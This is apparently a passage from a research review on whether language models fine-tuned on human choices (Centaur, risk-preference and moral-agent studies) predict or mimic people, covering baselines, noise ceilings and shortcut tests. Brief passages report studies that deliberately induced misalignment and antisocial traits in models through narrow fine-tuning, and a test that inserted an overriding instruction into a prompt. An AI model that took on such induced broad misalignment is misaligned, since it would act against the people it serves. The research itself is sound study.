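Buchanan and Foster then estimated β from the model's logits on new pairs. For the target of 0.0001, the estimate was 0.000087, with a standard error of 0.000003. For the target of 0.0045, it was 0.004560, with a standard error of 0.000017. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but their figures contradict this. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, and the estimates differ from the targets by about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors. The differences hardly matter in practice,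 since they would change the choice probabilities in the example above by less than half a percentage point.

The wording of the question may matter more. Before fine-tuning, the same Llama model had an estimated β of 0.0091 with the standard prompt, 0.0058 with a more neutral one and 0.00015 with a compact one. Rewording alone moved the estimate by about twice the distance between the two targets. Buchanan and Foster report this check only for models without the new training, so it is unclear whether the trained risk attitudes would persist if the wording changed.

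#### Learning from choices instead of logit gaps

One can also train on ordinary choices. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, used six utility functions, including one from prospect theory, to label randomly generated lotteries, and trained six models on each set of labels. Fine-tuning helped, but showing the models up to 40 labelled examples in the prompt did not. Preference optimisation did better than imitation in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and utility function. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the prospect theory target, accuracy on new lotteries was 85.2% after imitation and 92.6% after preference optimisation. The true utility function would reach only 94.7%, because the labels included some randomness.

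These figures may flatter preference optimisation, because accuracy does not register the overconfidence that this method can cause.

The effects of the training also carried over only partly to other kinds of risk. On a questionnaire about five areas of life, the models differed mainly in financial risk-taking and much less in ethical, social, recreational or health-related risks. Buchanan and Foster point out that people's risk attitudes also vary between areas, but the training would explain the models' pattern just as well as a human-like trait would, because Wang and colleagues used only lotteries about money.

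### Rational and moral players

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The "rational" agent was meant to choose based only on its own payoff. The "moral" agent was meant to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy. Each was trained on 400 examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding.

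In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other player gets 34. The agent assumes that 28% of second movers cooperate if the first mover cooperates, and 11% cooperate if the first mover defects. A rational agent moving first therefore expects 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting, so it cooperates. When it moves second and the first mover has cooperated, it defects, because 90 is more than 81.

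The moral agent also cooperates when it moves first, but it returns cooperation when it moves second. If both players followed this strategy, each would earn 81. If both cooperated when moving first but never returned cooperation, each would earn 62 on average, since each is equally likely to move first or second. Averaging these figures with the agent's expected payoffs against real opponents gives 65.3 for returning cooperation and 56.6 for not returning it.

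The training examples included such reasoning as well as the final choice. They also contained some human data, because the assumed cooperation rates came from an earlier experiment with 112 people.

After training, Lu and colleagues estimated each agent's preferences from its play in this game and two others. "Guilt" here means a dislike of earning more than the other player, and "moral weight" means how much an agent considers what would happen if both players acted the same way.

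| | Guilt | Moral weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rational agent: target | 0 | 0 |
| Rational agent: estimate | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Moral agent: target | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moral agent: estimate | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| People | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Training moved most of the estimates towards their targets, but the rational agent's moral weight moved away from its target. Lu and colleagues suggest that the games may not give a precise estimate of this weight, or that the training set was too small.

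In games outside the training data, the rational agent often failed to act rationally. In the trust game, one player can invest money with another, who then decides whether to return some of it. A self-interested player would keep everything, but the agent returned money 55% of the time, compared with 33% for people. In the ultimatum game, a player can accept a proposed split or reject it. In the most unequal version, accepting gave the player 15 points and rejecting gave 10, yet the agent always said it would reject, while people accepted 81% of the time.

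#### A comparison with human answers

Lu and colleagues also asked the agents about self-driving cars that must sacrifice either their passengers or a larger group of pedestrians. In the original study by Bonnefon and colleagues, people tended to approve of cars that save the most lives but preferred to buy ones that protect their passengers.

People rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. Their answers averaged 27 if a family member would be riding with them and 36.5 if a co-worker would. The rational agent averaged 20 and 87.5, and the moral agent 66 and 67. In the family case, the rational agent's average is close to the human one, but its individual answers are probably nothing like people's. Its answers had a standard deviation of 40, which is what one would get if a fifth of them were 100 and the rest 0.

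The agents also did not reproduce the central human finding, that people were more willing to buy the protective car. People's willingness to buy it was 46 with a family member and 41 with a co-worker, while neither trained agent went above 8. Lu and colleagues describe their aim as giving agents interpretable preferences, and they do not claim to have reproduced human behaviour.

### Why recovering the target says little about people

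A model successfully trained to behave like a depressed person provides no new support for the description of depression that its designer began with, because it was trained to match that description.

Suppose the claim is that withdrawing from others makes people think worse of themselves. By Bayes' rule, a result changes the odds of a claim as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(result if the claim is true) / P(result if it is false)

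A model trained on withdrawn and self-blaming responses would probably score high on a depression questionnaire whether or not it is a good model of human depression, because the examples and the questionnaire cover many of the same symptoms. A high score is therefore little evidence that it is a good model.

The same problem affects the more exact studies. Buchanan and Foster found that their formula explained more than 99% of the variation in the trained models' logit gaps. But they had used the formula to produce the training targets, so the close fit does not suggest that investors follow it.

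Some results go beyond the training labels. Milano and Marocco found that their depressed models also scored about 0.80 for anxiety, which was not a training target. This may come from pretraining on a large amount of text in which depressed people are also anxious. Such text contains real information about people, along with stereotypes and published psychology, so data from patients are needed to test whether the link is equally strong in them.

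The separation between depression and paranoia needs the same check. Milano and Marocco consider it a success that their training separated the two, but they also call them comorbidities, meaning that they occur together in patients. A model of patients should reproduce the actual overlap, which may be larger than the overlap between two separately written datasets.

### Controls that could provide evidence about people

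Training a model towards a chosen behaviour can provide evidence about people if the model also shows a behaviour that its designer did not put in the training data, and independent human data show the same behaviour. Suppose a researcher trains a model to prefer 3 points for sure over an 80% chance of 4 points, and to make similarly cautious choices in many other lotteries about gains, but includes no losses in the training data. She then asks the model to choose between losing 3 points for sure and an 80% chance of losing 4. Separately, she recruits people, selects those who are most cautious about gains, and records how they choose between losses. The result would be worth explaining if the model took the risky option about as often as these people did.

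A researcher who trains a model to choose cautiously between lotteries, then finds a pattern in its choices about losses, would still need to show that the cautious training produced that pattern. The best check is to train other copies of the model on the same lotteries with different labels. One copy could learn to take the risky option, and another to take whichever option comes first. If all the copies make the same choices about losses, the pattern was probably there from the start or came from training on lotteries in general. Milano and Marocco's healthy, random and generally negative versions serve a similar purpose.

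She should also repeat the training with several random seeds, because the seed can affect the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. If the share of risky choices ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 across runs, a single run that matches the human share of 0.6 may do so by chance. The uncertainty estimates in the studies of depression, portfolios and economic games reflect only differences between prompts, portfolio pairs or simulated sessions with a model that has already been trained. Results could differ more between training runs.

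Settings that seem unrelated to the target can also affect the result. Buchanan and Foster trained three models towards a β of 0.0001 and varied only the scale factor κ. They measured how stable the odds of choosing one portfolio over another were when a worse third one was added, with 1 meaning no change. The score was 0.95 with κ at 1 and 0.50 with κ at 4.

Milano and Marocco found similar shifts in Llama and Qwen, which makes it less likely that their method works only because of a quirk of one model. This similarity is weaker evidence about people, because developers train different model families on largely similar text. If that text contains a false stereotype about depression, both models may reproduce it.

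Testing a model on tasks it was not trained on shows how far the trained behaviour extends. Showing that the behaviour is human-like also requires comparing it with human data, on more than one measure. In Lu and colleagues' study, the rational agent was trained towards a guilt estimate of zero but missed that target and ended up at 0.22, very close to the human 0.24. Even so, it did not play like people. It always cooperated when moving first in the prisoner's dilemma, while people did so 30% of the time.

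The human data should come from the group in question, include a comparison group, and ideally be new, so that the model cannot have been trained on the results. For depression, researchers would give the same scenarios and questionnaires to patients and to people without the condition. They could then test whether the gap between the depressed and healthy versions of the model resembles the gap between the two groups, including on answers not used in training.

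*“Dark Triad” Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this design. The researchers first measured antisocial personality traits such as narcissism and psychopathy in people, then induced the same traits in models by narrow fine-tuning and compared the models with the people. The human measurements make it possible to detect where a model fails to match people. The comparison is most informative for behaviour that the training examples did not already describe.

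### Uses that do not depend on resemblance to people

Induction is also useful for experiments on models. Researchers can train two identical copies on data that differ in one feature, and attribute any consistent difference in how the models behave to that feature. This is often impossible or unethical with people. Researchers couldn't make a random half of their participants depressed, for example. With models, they can also try to undo the change. OpenAI found that when narrow fine-tuning had made a model broadly misaligned, further training on correct information could push it back towards helpful behaviour. Milano and Marocco leave open whether something similar would reverse the traits they induced.

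Such experiments can suggest hypotheses about people. If training on withdrawal raises anxiety scores but training on self-blame does not, a clinical researcher might look for the same difference in patients. This is an inexpensive way to generate hypotheses, but the evidence for them has to come from tests with patients. How useful it is depends on how often the hypotheses turn out to be right, compared with those researchers would have had anyway.

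The case for training a model towards a chosen behaviour is strongest when the model has to act on someone's stated preferences. If an investor wants a β of 0.0045, a model that reliably chooses accordingly is successful, even if no other investor has that preference. It doesn't matter here that the model only shows the behaviour it was trained to show, because that is the purpose of the training. Wang and colleagues suggest surveying the person or company that will use the model and deriving the target behaviour from their answers.

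A model's default behaviour may not suit the user. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, found that newer models were mostly close to risk-neutral, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. Describing the desired preference in a prompt may not be enough. When Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o to be self-interested, it still cooperated a great deal and responded little to the payoffs.

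The choice of preference can also affect other people, such as customers, who benefit from lower prices. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.93. When the instructions stressed long-run profit, prices ended up averaging 1.84 for untrained GPT-4o agents, 1.73 for rational agents and 1.64 for moral agents. Each pairing was run only three times, so the exact differences are uncertain.

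Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's answers to lottery questions may not predict how it behaves as an agent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a utility ranking to the choices of each of seven models and predicted new choices with an average accuracy of 94.4%, but it is mainly about the gap between such preferences and what the models do. Asking for an explanation before the answer can also change the result. In Buchanan and Foster's tests, it lowered the original Llama model's β from 0.0091 to 0.0050. Their fine-tuned versions learned to give a one-letter answer immediately, so an investor would need to test them again before letting them reason at length about real money.

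## Testing predictions for new people and new tasks

Researchers test a model of human choice on data they kept out of training, and the meaning of a good score depends on which data they kept out. If they hold back some participants from every experiment, the model has still trained on the instructions, the problems and many other people's answers. If they hold back a whole experiment, the model has trained on none of these, although it may have trained on something very similar.

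Suppose 60% of the training participants chose 3 points for sure over an 80% chance of 4 points. A model can predict new participants' first choices on this problem as well as possible by memorising that percentage. But the percentage doesn't help when the sure payment changes to 2 points. For that problem, the model needs something more general, such as how much people will give up for certainty.

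### Four kinds of novelty

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new people and on three kinds of new experiment. The table compares its average negative log-likelihood (lower is better) with the scores of Llama before fine-tuning and of the cognitive models.

| What is new | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 | varies |
| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
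| The task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| The domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none | about 1.61 |

Centaur predicted new people's choices better than the cognitive models in every experiment except a grammar test. The competing model there was a table of how often training participants had given each answer at each point in the test, rather than a real theory. It scored 1.41 to Centaur's 1.44, where lower is better. Such a table can predict well when new people answer the same questions.

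The test with a new cover story used the two-step task. In the version Centaur trained on, people choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. In the test version, they ride magic carpets instead. The problem's structure stays the same, so the test mainly shows that Centaur's predictions don't depend on the words "spaceship" and "alien".

Binz and colleagues tested a change of structure with Maggie's farm, a game in which people choose repeatedly between three options with unknown payoffs. Psych-101 has similar games with two options and with more than three, but none with three. Centaur therefore had to interpolate between familiar tasks, which is easier than generalizing to tasks outside their range.

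The new domain was logical reasoning, and this result is weaker than it looks. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test and had five possible answers each. Giving every answer equal probability scores ln 5 = 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. That benchmark may not be exact, because participants may also have typed in estimates of their own performance, which are harder to predict. Oh and Gobet describe such a mixture in the grammar test. Both tests come from a 2021 paper by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of low performers to overrate themselves, so Centaur had probably trained on an experiment with much the same format. Centaur clearly improved on Llama, but part of the improvement may have come from training on that format.

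Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur and Llama on six more experiments from outside the training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Centaur scored better in all six, although the difference in one, a long sequential decision task, could easily be chance (p = 0.14).

### How large the gains are

Log scores are easier to interpret when converted into probabilities. A model that gave every observed choice a probability of e^(−0.44) = 0.64 would get Centaur's score of 0.44. The equivalent probabilities are 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the cognitive models. Centaur's typical probability for a new person's actual choice is therefore seven or eight percentage points higher than those of the other models.

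Over an average session of 178 choices, a small lead of 0.14 per choice makes the whole sequence e^(0.14 × 178), or roughly 70 billion, times more probable under Centaur than under Llama. We can therefore be nearly certain that Centaur is the better predictor while still being quite unsure what a participant will do next.

These typical probabilities mix very different tasks. In many experiments people press one of two keys, so a guess already gets 0.5. In one slot-machine game they choose among 30 options. Centaur's score there is 1.83, a typical probability of only 0.16, but a guess would get 0.03. Oh and Gobet correct for this with

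(ln k − L) / ln k

where k is the number of options and L is the model's score. The result is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Over 34 experiments with a clear number of options, the cognitive models average 0.30 and Centaur 0.47. The gap is widest in decision-making tasks such as lotteries (0.27 against 0.56) and much narrower in slot-machine games (0.39 against 0.46).

The method of averaging also affects the score. Binz and colleagues average over choices, so longer experiments count for more. Oh and Gobet give each task equal weight, and when they ran Centaur themselves, it scored 0.524 over 38 tasks. Because the two methods differ, comparing that figure with 0.44 doesn't show that the model got worse.

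Centaur beats the cognitive model on a go/no-go task, scoring 0.00 against 0.08 (lower is better). We learn nothing about people from this result. Participants in the task respond to some signals and hold back on others, but Oh and Gobet point out that the transcripts mark only the "go" responses, so there is only one possible answer to predict.

Binz and colleagues report a t value of 144 for Centaur's lead over Llama, with 1,985,732 degrees of freedom. That number comes from counting each of the 992,867 test choices as a separate observation for each model. Choices by the same person resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger. I doubt that this threatens the main result, since fine-tuning improved the fit in every experiment. But error bars need to reflect variation between people for claims about new people, and variation between tasks for claims about new tasks.

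### How predictable the choices are

Whether 0.64 is a good result depends on the noise ceiling, the best prediction possible given that people's choices are partly random. With an estimate of the ceiling, one can work out a model's completeness:

completeness = (L_naive − L_model) / (L_naive − L_best)

Here L_naive is the score of a simple baseline such as guessing, and L_best is the best achievable score. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) gives an example with a completeness of 0.25, meaning the model removes a quarter of the error that any model could remove. In the lottery where 60 of 100 people take the sure option, guessing scores 0.693 and the best policy scores 0.673. A model that scores 0.683 improves on guessing by only 0.010, but its completeness is 0.5 because that is half of the possible improvement.

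The simplest way to estimate L_best is to record how people in one part of the data responded to each problem and use that record to predict the rest. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) does this with a lookup table for lotteries, games and attempts to produce random sequences. If a theory predicts much less accurately than the table, a better theory could improve the predictions using the same information, but once a theory matches the table, only new information about the problem or the person can improve them.

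A lookup table needs many people per problem, and choices13k has only about 16. If the true share is 0.6 and a researcher estimates it from 15 people to predict the sixteenth person's choice, the expected score is roughly 0.70, even after a small adjustment to avoid probabilities of zero. That is worse than a coin flip, although the best achievable expected score is 0.673. A researcher who treated 0.70 as the limit would wrongly conclude that there was nothing to learn.

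An alternative is to train a flexible model on many problems at once, so that similar problems share information. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) sets its benchmarks this way. Its theory captured over 90% of the predictable variation in choices between lotteries and between payments at different times, and 70% in choices between options with several attributes. These percentages are too high if the flexible model fails to capture a pattern. Oh and Gobet suggest using their small fine-tuned models as ceilings in the same way, but only for types of experiment in the training data.

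A ceiling also depends on what one treats as known, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) discusses for brain recordings. If the aim is to predict a particular recording, everything reproducible about it counts toward the ceiling. The ceiling is lower if the aim is to capture what brains have in common, because only signals shared by most people count. For choices, the ceiling likewise depends on whether the model is given only the problem or also information about the person choosing.

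This explains why Centaur did substantially better than the supposed limit on two datasets, choices13k and a study of choices between earlier and later payments. Binz and colleagues' estimate of the noise ceiling treated each choice as separate, while Centaur had access to the participant's earlier choices. They couldn't estimate a standard noise ceiling for most of Psych-101, because each choice depends on what happened before and hardly any two people share the same history.

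They then had Centaur predict each choice without that history. It did about as well as the cognitive models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling. With the history, it had scored 0.43 in both experiments, against 0.66 for the cognitive models. The prompt without history was unlike most of Centaur's training text, which may have made its predictions somewhat worse. Still, on these two datasets its lead seems to come almost entirely from having a person's earlier choices in the prompt.

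### Fairness to the cognitive models

That finding bears on whether the comparison with cognitive models was fair. Psychologists usually fit these models to each participant separately, because people differ in how quickly they learn or how much they dislike risk. Binz and colleagues instead fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants and applied it to the new ones.

Nobody can fit parameters to a person before seeing any of that person's choices, so the cognitive models use the same parameters for every new participant. These parameters stay fixed throughout the session, while Centaur can adjust to the person as the session goes on. Some of the cognitive models do track the rewards a participant has received, but they still assume that everyone learns from those rewards at the same speed.

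Using one parameter for everyone can make a model's score much worse. Suppose 100 people face the lottery many times. Sixty of them take the sure option 90% of the time and the other forty take it 15% of the time, so the overall share is 60%. A model with one shared parameter can do no better than 0.673, while the same model with a parameter for each person scores 0.364. This improvement of 0.31 requires no change of theory and is more than twice Centaur's average lead of 0.13 over the cognitive models.

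Real people may not differ this much, and fitting a theory to each person doesn't always make it predict well. In one experiment on choosing between products with expert ratings, Binz and colleagues fitted cognitive models of the original study's three strategies to each participant, but these still did worse than Centaur. After the researchers revised the theory, a readable model with two parameters per person reached an AIC of 71.7, against 72.5 for Centaur. (AIC measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and lower is better.) So at least here, the older theories were missing something about people.

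In the transfer test on Maggie's farm, the cognitive model kept the parameters it had learned from a similar game with two options. One of them sets how strongly a difference in payoffs affects the choice. If the new game uses a different scale of points, the old value can make the model's choices far too random or far too certain. Its score of 0.98, not much better than guessing, may therefore be due more to the borrowed parameters than to the theory. Centaur had no training on Maggie's farm either, but it could again adjust to each player from the choices in the prompt.

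A fairer test would let both models learn about the new person. Researchers could use the first half of each session to estimate the cognitive model's parameters for that participant, then compare both models' predictions on the second half. They could also start from the distribution of parameters in the training group and update it after every choice, which would let the cognitive model make sensible predictions from the first trial. Centaur might well still predict better, but its lead would be easier to interpret.

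### When the size of the model matters

Oh and Gobet's fourteen models have between 135 million and 14 billion parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. For new people in familiar experiments, model size makes little difference. Fine-tuning improved the score by an average of 0.188 across the eight Qwen and Llama models, while going from the smallest to the largest Qwen model improved it by only 0.019.

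A model needs 8 billion parameters to match the reproduced Centaur on new participants when its adapter has rank 4, but only 0.6 billion when the rank is 32. The comparison puts Centaur at a slight disadvantage, because its base model was older and stored its weights less precisely. The reproduced version also scored slightly worse than the published one, probably because of changes in software.

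Model size matters much more on new experiments than on familiar ones. At rank 16, the eight models differ by at most 0.028 on familiar experiments but by up to 0.244 on eighteen unseen ones. Binz and colleagues had noticed something similar with Minitaur, their 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur, which did well near its training data but was less reliable elsewhere.

| Starting model | Unseen experiments, before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
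|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1B | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3B | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Llama 8B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The table shows that all eight models improved on their own starting points by 0.08 to 0.12, which suggests that training on human choices does transfer. Only three fine-tuned models, the Qwen models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, beat the untuned Qwen3 14B (0.869), because the small models started too far behind.

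The count of three also depends on the measure. Two of the unseen experiments ask for numbers instead of a choice between options, and their scores of around 3 or 4 strongly affect the average. On the corrected scale from 0 to 1, which covers the fifteen experiments with a clear number of options, five fine-tuned models beat the untuned Qwen3 14B and a sixth ties with it. Centaur comes first on this scale at 0.46, followed by the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B at 0.45. In the plain average, where lower is better, Centaur scored 0.82 and came behind that model, which scored 0.79.

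Averages also hide some tasks on which fine-tuning made a model worse. In the Stroop task, which measures how well people ignore distracting information, fine-tuning made the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model much worse, from 0.28 to 0.63, while the 14-billion-parameter version improved from 0.21 to 0.15. Anyone planning to use a small model on a new experiment should check it on that experiment, even if its average is good.

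### What Centaur's gain on new tasks shows

In their 2026 study of post-training, Binz and colleagues report that Centaur gained d = 0.28 on new tasks from Psych-201, with a standard error of 0.10, so the plausible range is about 0.08 to 0.48. This gain seems at first to conflict with Oh and Gobet's count of only three.

The first result is evidence that training on human choices makes a large model better, on average, at predicting people in new tasks. It doesn't show that Centaur beats every other untuned model, or a cognitive model designed for the new task. Oh and Gobet's count shows that a bigger or newer model without such training can be a better choice for a researcher than a small model with it, but this doesn't mean the training failed.

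Neither result shows much about how far the transfer extends. Seven of Oh and Gobet's eighteen experiments are slot-machine games, two-step tasks or close variants, which are common in Psych-101. The others include grammar judgements, word problems and mental arithmetic. On the arithmetic task, the eight fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models did about as well as guessing, while Centaur did somewhat better (0.55, against 0.69 for guessing, where lower is better).

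### A transfer test with strategic games

A better score on a new task can also come from a change unrelated to the task. A Princeton senior thesis, *Training Large Language Models on Human Strategic Behavior* (2026), provides an example. It uses more than 2,400 games in which two players each choose between two actions, and the payoffs depend on both choices. The main task is to predict what share of people would choose each action.

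None of the twelve language models tested predicted people's choices as well as a traditional model in which people think only a few steps ahead and choose with some noise. Fine-tuning four of them improved their predictions. To test transfer, the fine-tuned models then played the games themselves instead of predicting other people's choices. Their choice probabilities moved closer to both human behaviour and Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. But the models had become less confident by about the same amount in every game, whatever its payoffs.

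Suppose 60% of people choose the first action in one game and 90% do in another, while the model gives that action a probability of 0.99 in both. Its average score is 1.16, where lower is better. If training lowers the probability to 0.75 in both games, the score falls to 0.56, close to the best possible score of 0.50. Becoming less confident gives the model about 90% of the possible improvement, even though it has not learned any difference between the games.

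Researchers can easily check for this by softening all the untuned model's probabilities by one common factor, chosen to best fit the training data. If the fine-tuned model predicts new games no better than this adjusted model, it has learned how noisy people are in general, but may have learned nothing about which games make them hesitate.

### Choices for the tester

Holding back people is enough to test predictions for new people, but a test of predictions for new tasks should hold back whole families of experiments, including those with the same format or from the same paper. A single transfer test is a small sample. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) repeats the test over many combinations of training and test domains and derives a range for the prediction error in a new domain. In its tests on lotteries, economic models transferred more reliably than two black-box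 algorithms. Centaur's success on Maggie's farm suggests the opposite, but it involves only one pair of tasks, and the two black-box algorithms, unlike Centaur, were not pretrained on text.

Several baselines are worth including because each rules out a different explanation. The same model before fine-tuning shows what the training added, and the strongest untuned model shows whether the training was worthwhile. A lookup table shows how well remembering old answers would predict new ones. A cognitive model that adapts to each person shows whether the language model has an advantage beyond adapting to the participant. These baselines don't establish which parts of the prompt a model relies on, so Oh and Gobet also masked parts of it. They also don't test open-loop simulation, where the model has to continue from its own choices.

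It helps to report scores both over the whole vocabulary and rescaled over the valid answers. Untuned Llama scored 0.73 on choices between earlier and later payments, which is worse than a coin flip, so some of Centaur's gain there may come from learning the format or becoming less confident. Oh and Gobet found a more extreme case in two models that Kolluri and colleagues trained on social science experiments. These averaged 8.65 and 15.07 on Psych-101, where an even guess averages 0.98. Oh and Gobet attribute this to the difference between predicting a population and following one person through a session. But a score of 15.07 corresponds to a probability of about one in 3.5 million for the observed response. The models probably put almost no probability on the valid keys, and rescaling would show what they had learned about the choices.

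Finally, testers need to check whether the training data included the answers. Binz and colleagues checked for memorisation using only the text before the first choice, in transcripts they had written themselves. Llama could have been trained on the original papers, which report the typical results, and the new wording could have kept this check from detecting that. Newer models may also have been trained on the training part of Psych-101, which is now public. The test part is available only on request.

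A score that is too good can also be a sign of a flawed test. In one Psych-101 task, people uncover squares on a seven-by-seven board. Centaur's published score is 1.87, but several of Oh and Gobet's models score 0.00, which would mean predicting almost every square that a new person picks. People are unlikely to be that predictable, so something in the transcripts or the scoring probably gives the answer away. Oh and Gobet's main comparison leaves this task out because there is no cognitive model for it. In their average over all 46 tasks, the fine-tuned Qwen3 14B leads the reproduced Centaur by 0.07, and this task accounts for about 0.05 of that.

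## Testing which information the predictions use

People tend to repeat their earlier choices. Neuroscience News describes research at TU Dresden that found this habit in nine new experiments and six older datasets. Because of this habit, a model can score well without using the payoffs if it has learned only to predict that people will press the same key again. If people repeat their last key press on 80% of trials, a model that always gives that key a probability of 0.8 scores 0.50 on average (lower is better), compared with 0.69 for guessing. A model could also score well without using the payoffs if people alternated regularly between keys.

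This is a shortcut, a regularity that lets a model predict well without using the information the person acted on. It stops working when the payoffs change, because the model would still predict the same keys. It may also fail when the model makes the choices itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but in some simulated runs it never adapted after the rewards reversed.

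To look for a shortcut, researchers remove information the participant needed, such as the payoffs, and check whether the predictions remain accurate. If they do, the remaining text was enough to predict the participant's choices. If accuracy drops sharply, the model probably used the missing information, although altering the prompt can also reduce accuracy for other reasons.

### The first tests on Centaur

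*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) tested the effects of the task description and the record of past choices separately. In a slot-machine game with 30 options, Xie and Zhu deleted the aim of the game, the reward structure and all the feedback, leaving only the permitted responses, a marker for each new block and the choices themselves. In another task, where people make a judgement from several cues, they deleted the cues. Even with no psychological task in the prompt, Centaur still beat the cognitive models. When they kept the task and removed the earlier choices, Centaur underperformed. Binz and colleagues had already found that Centaur lost nearly all its lead on lotteries and delayed payments without the participant's history.

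Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur might have worked out the task from whatever text remained, so they made more drastic changes. They used the four tasks on which they judged Centaur to capture behaviour best, and altered the prompts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the full record of trials.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output J, whatever else the text contained.
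- They removed everything except the choices.

When only the choices were left in the prompt, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four tasks. In the other two conditions, it beat them on all four and beat Llama without fine-tuning on two. But Centaur always predicted significantly better with the intact prompt than with any altered one, so it was using some of the removed information. Liu and Ding acknowledge this sensitivity to context but conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

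These four tasks also have the largest published gaps between Centaur and the cognitive models, so Centaur's predictions could get much worse and still beat theirs. In one task, people decide which trees to plant in two gardens. The cognitive model scores 0.91, which is worse than the 0.69 for a 50/50 guess, so Centaur could beat it just by guessing. A comparison with guessing would have been more informative.

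### Should Centaur obey a misleading instruction?

Liu and Ding reason that a model which followed the instruction would always choose J. That would be a fair test of an assistant, but Centaur was trained to predict what participants did. The altered prompt contains an order to press J, followed by a long record of someone pressing other keys as well as J. This person will probably go on ignoring the order, so a model that switched to J every time would predict their choices less accurately.

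The condition without instructions has a similar problem. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the task to fall to about chance without them, but the trials still show the options and the outcomes. A human reader could probably work out from "you press I and get −50 points" that the aim is to collect points.

Their concern still matters to anyone using the model on a new experiment, where a single sentence in the instructions may change what people do. A better test would use an instruction that real participants follow. For example, researchers could tell half of them to win points and the other half to lose points, then check whether the model predicts the difference between the groups. The first choice of each session would be especially useful because the model cannot predict it from earlier choices.

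### Removing one kind of information at a time

Oh and Gobet replied to both critiques with a much larger study. They divided each transcript into instructions, stimuli (what the participant sees), feedback and past choices, and tested eight fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models.

Their new condition masks the content of stimuli and feedback but keeps the layout. In a lottery problem, the payoffs and probabilities of option E become "some outcomes", and "you receive 4.0 points" becomes "you receive some points". One short sentence naming the keys replaces the instructions. A model that had learned only where responses appear in the text and how they tend to follow one another should still predict responses well in this condition. A further condition, history only, keeps just the sentence about the keys and the record of key presses.

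They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survives each change:

R = (ln k − NLL after removal) / (ln k − original NLL)

Here k is the number of response options and NLL is the average negative log-likelihood. R is 1 if removing information leaves the model's NLL unchanged and 0 if the model falls to the level of guessing. In a task with two options, guessing gives an NLL of ln 2 = 0.693. If removing the instructions raises a model's NLL from 0.45 to 0.49, then R = 0.203/0.243, or about 0.84.

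| Prompt | Mean R over 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | 0.84 |
| Content of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| History only | −0.26 |

All eight models showed the same ordering. Masking the content caused about three-quarters of the total loss. Oh and Gobet conclude that neither the history of choices nor the layout of the trials is enough to explain the models' accuracy.

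Removing the instructions made the predictions only slightly worse, which agrees with Liu and Ding's results. This may not hold for new experiments, because the models had trained on these same 27 experiments and could probably recognise each one from the wording of its trials.

### Tasks where the history is enough

Averages of R can mislead because R has no lower limit, so a few very negative values can outweigh many positive ones. Oh and Gobet also publish Centaur's own scores on each experiment, which vary widely. The table gives six of these scores as average negative log-likelihoods (lower is better).

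| Experiment | Complete prompt | Content masked | History only | Even guess | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options with several attributes | 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Planting trees | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Lotteries (choices13k) | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Iowa gambling task | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| Slot machines with 30 options | 1.82 | 2.45 | 2.62 | 3.40 | 2.76 |
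| Two-step task (2016 version) | 0.48 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

In the first task, Centaur predicts choices almost perfectly when given the attributes, but does slightly worse than guessing when they are removed. A model that relied only on past choices could not produce that pattern. On choices13k, however, Centaur predicts choices between lotteries without being given the lotteries, and does so better than a cognitive model that is given them. People in this dataset choose several times between the same two lotteries, so someone who has just pressed S twice will probably press it again.

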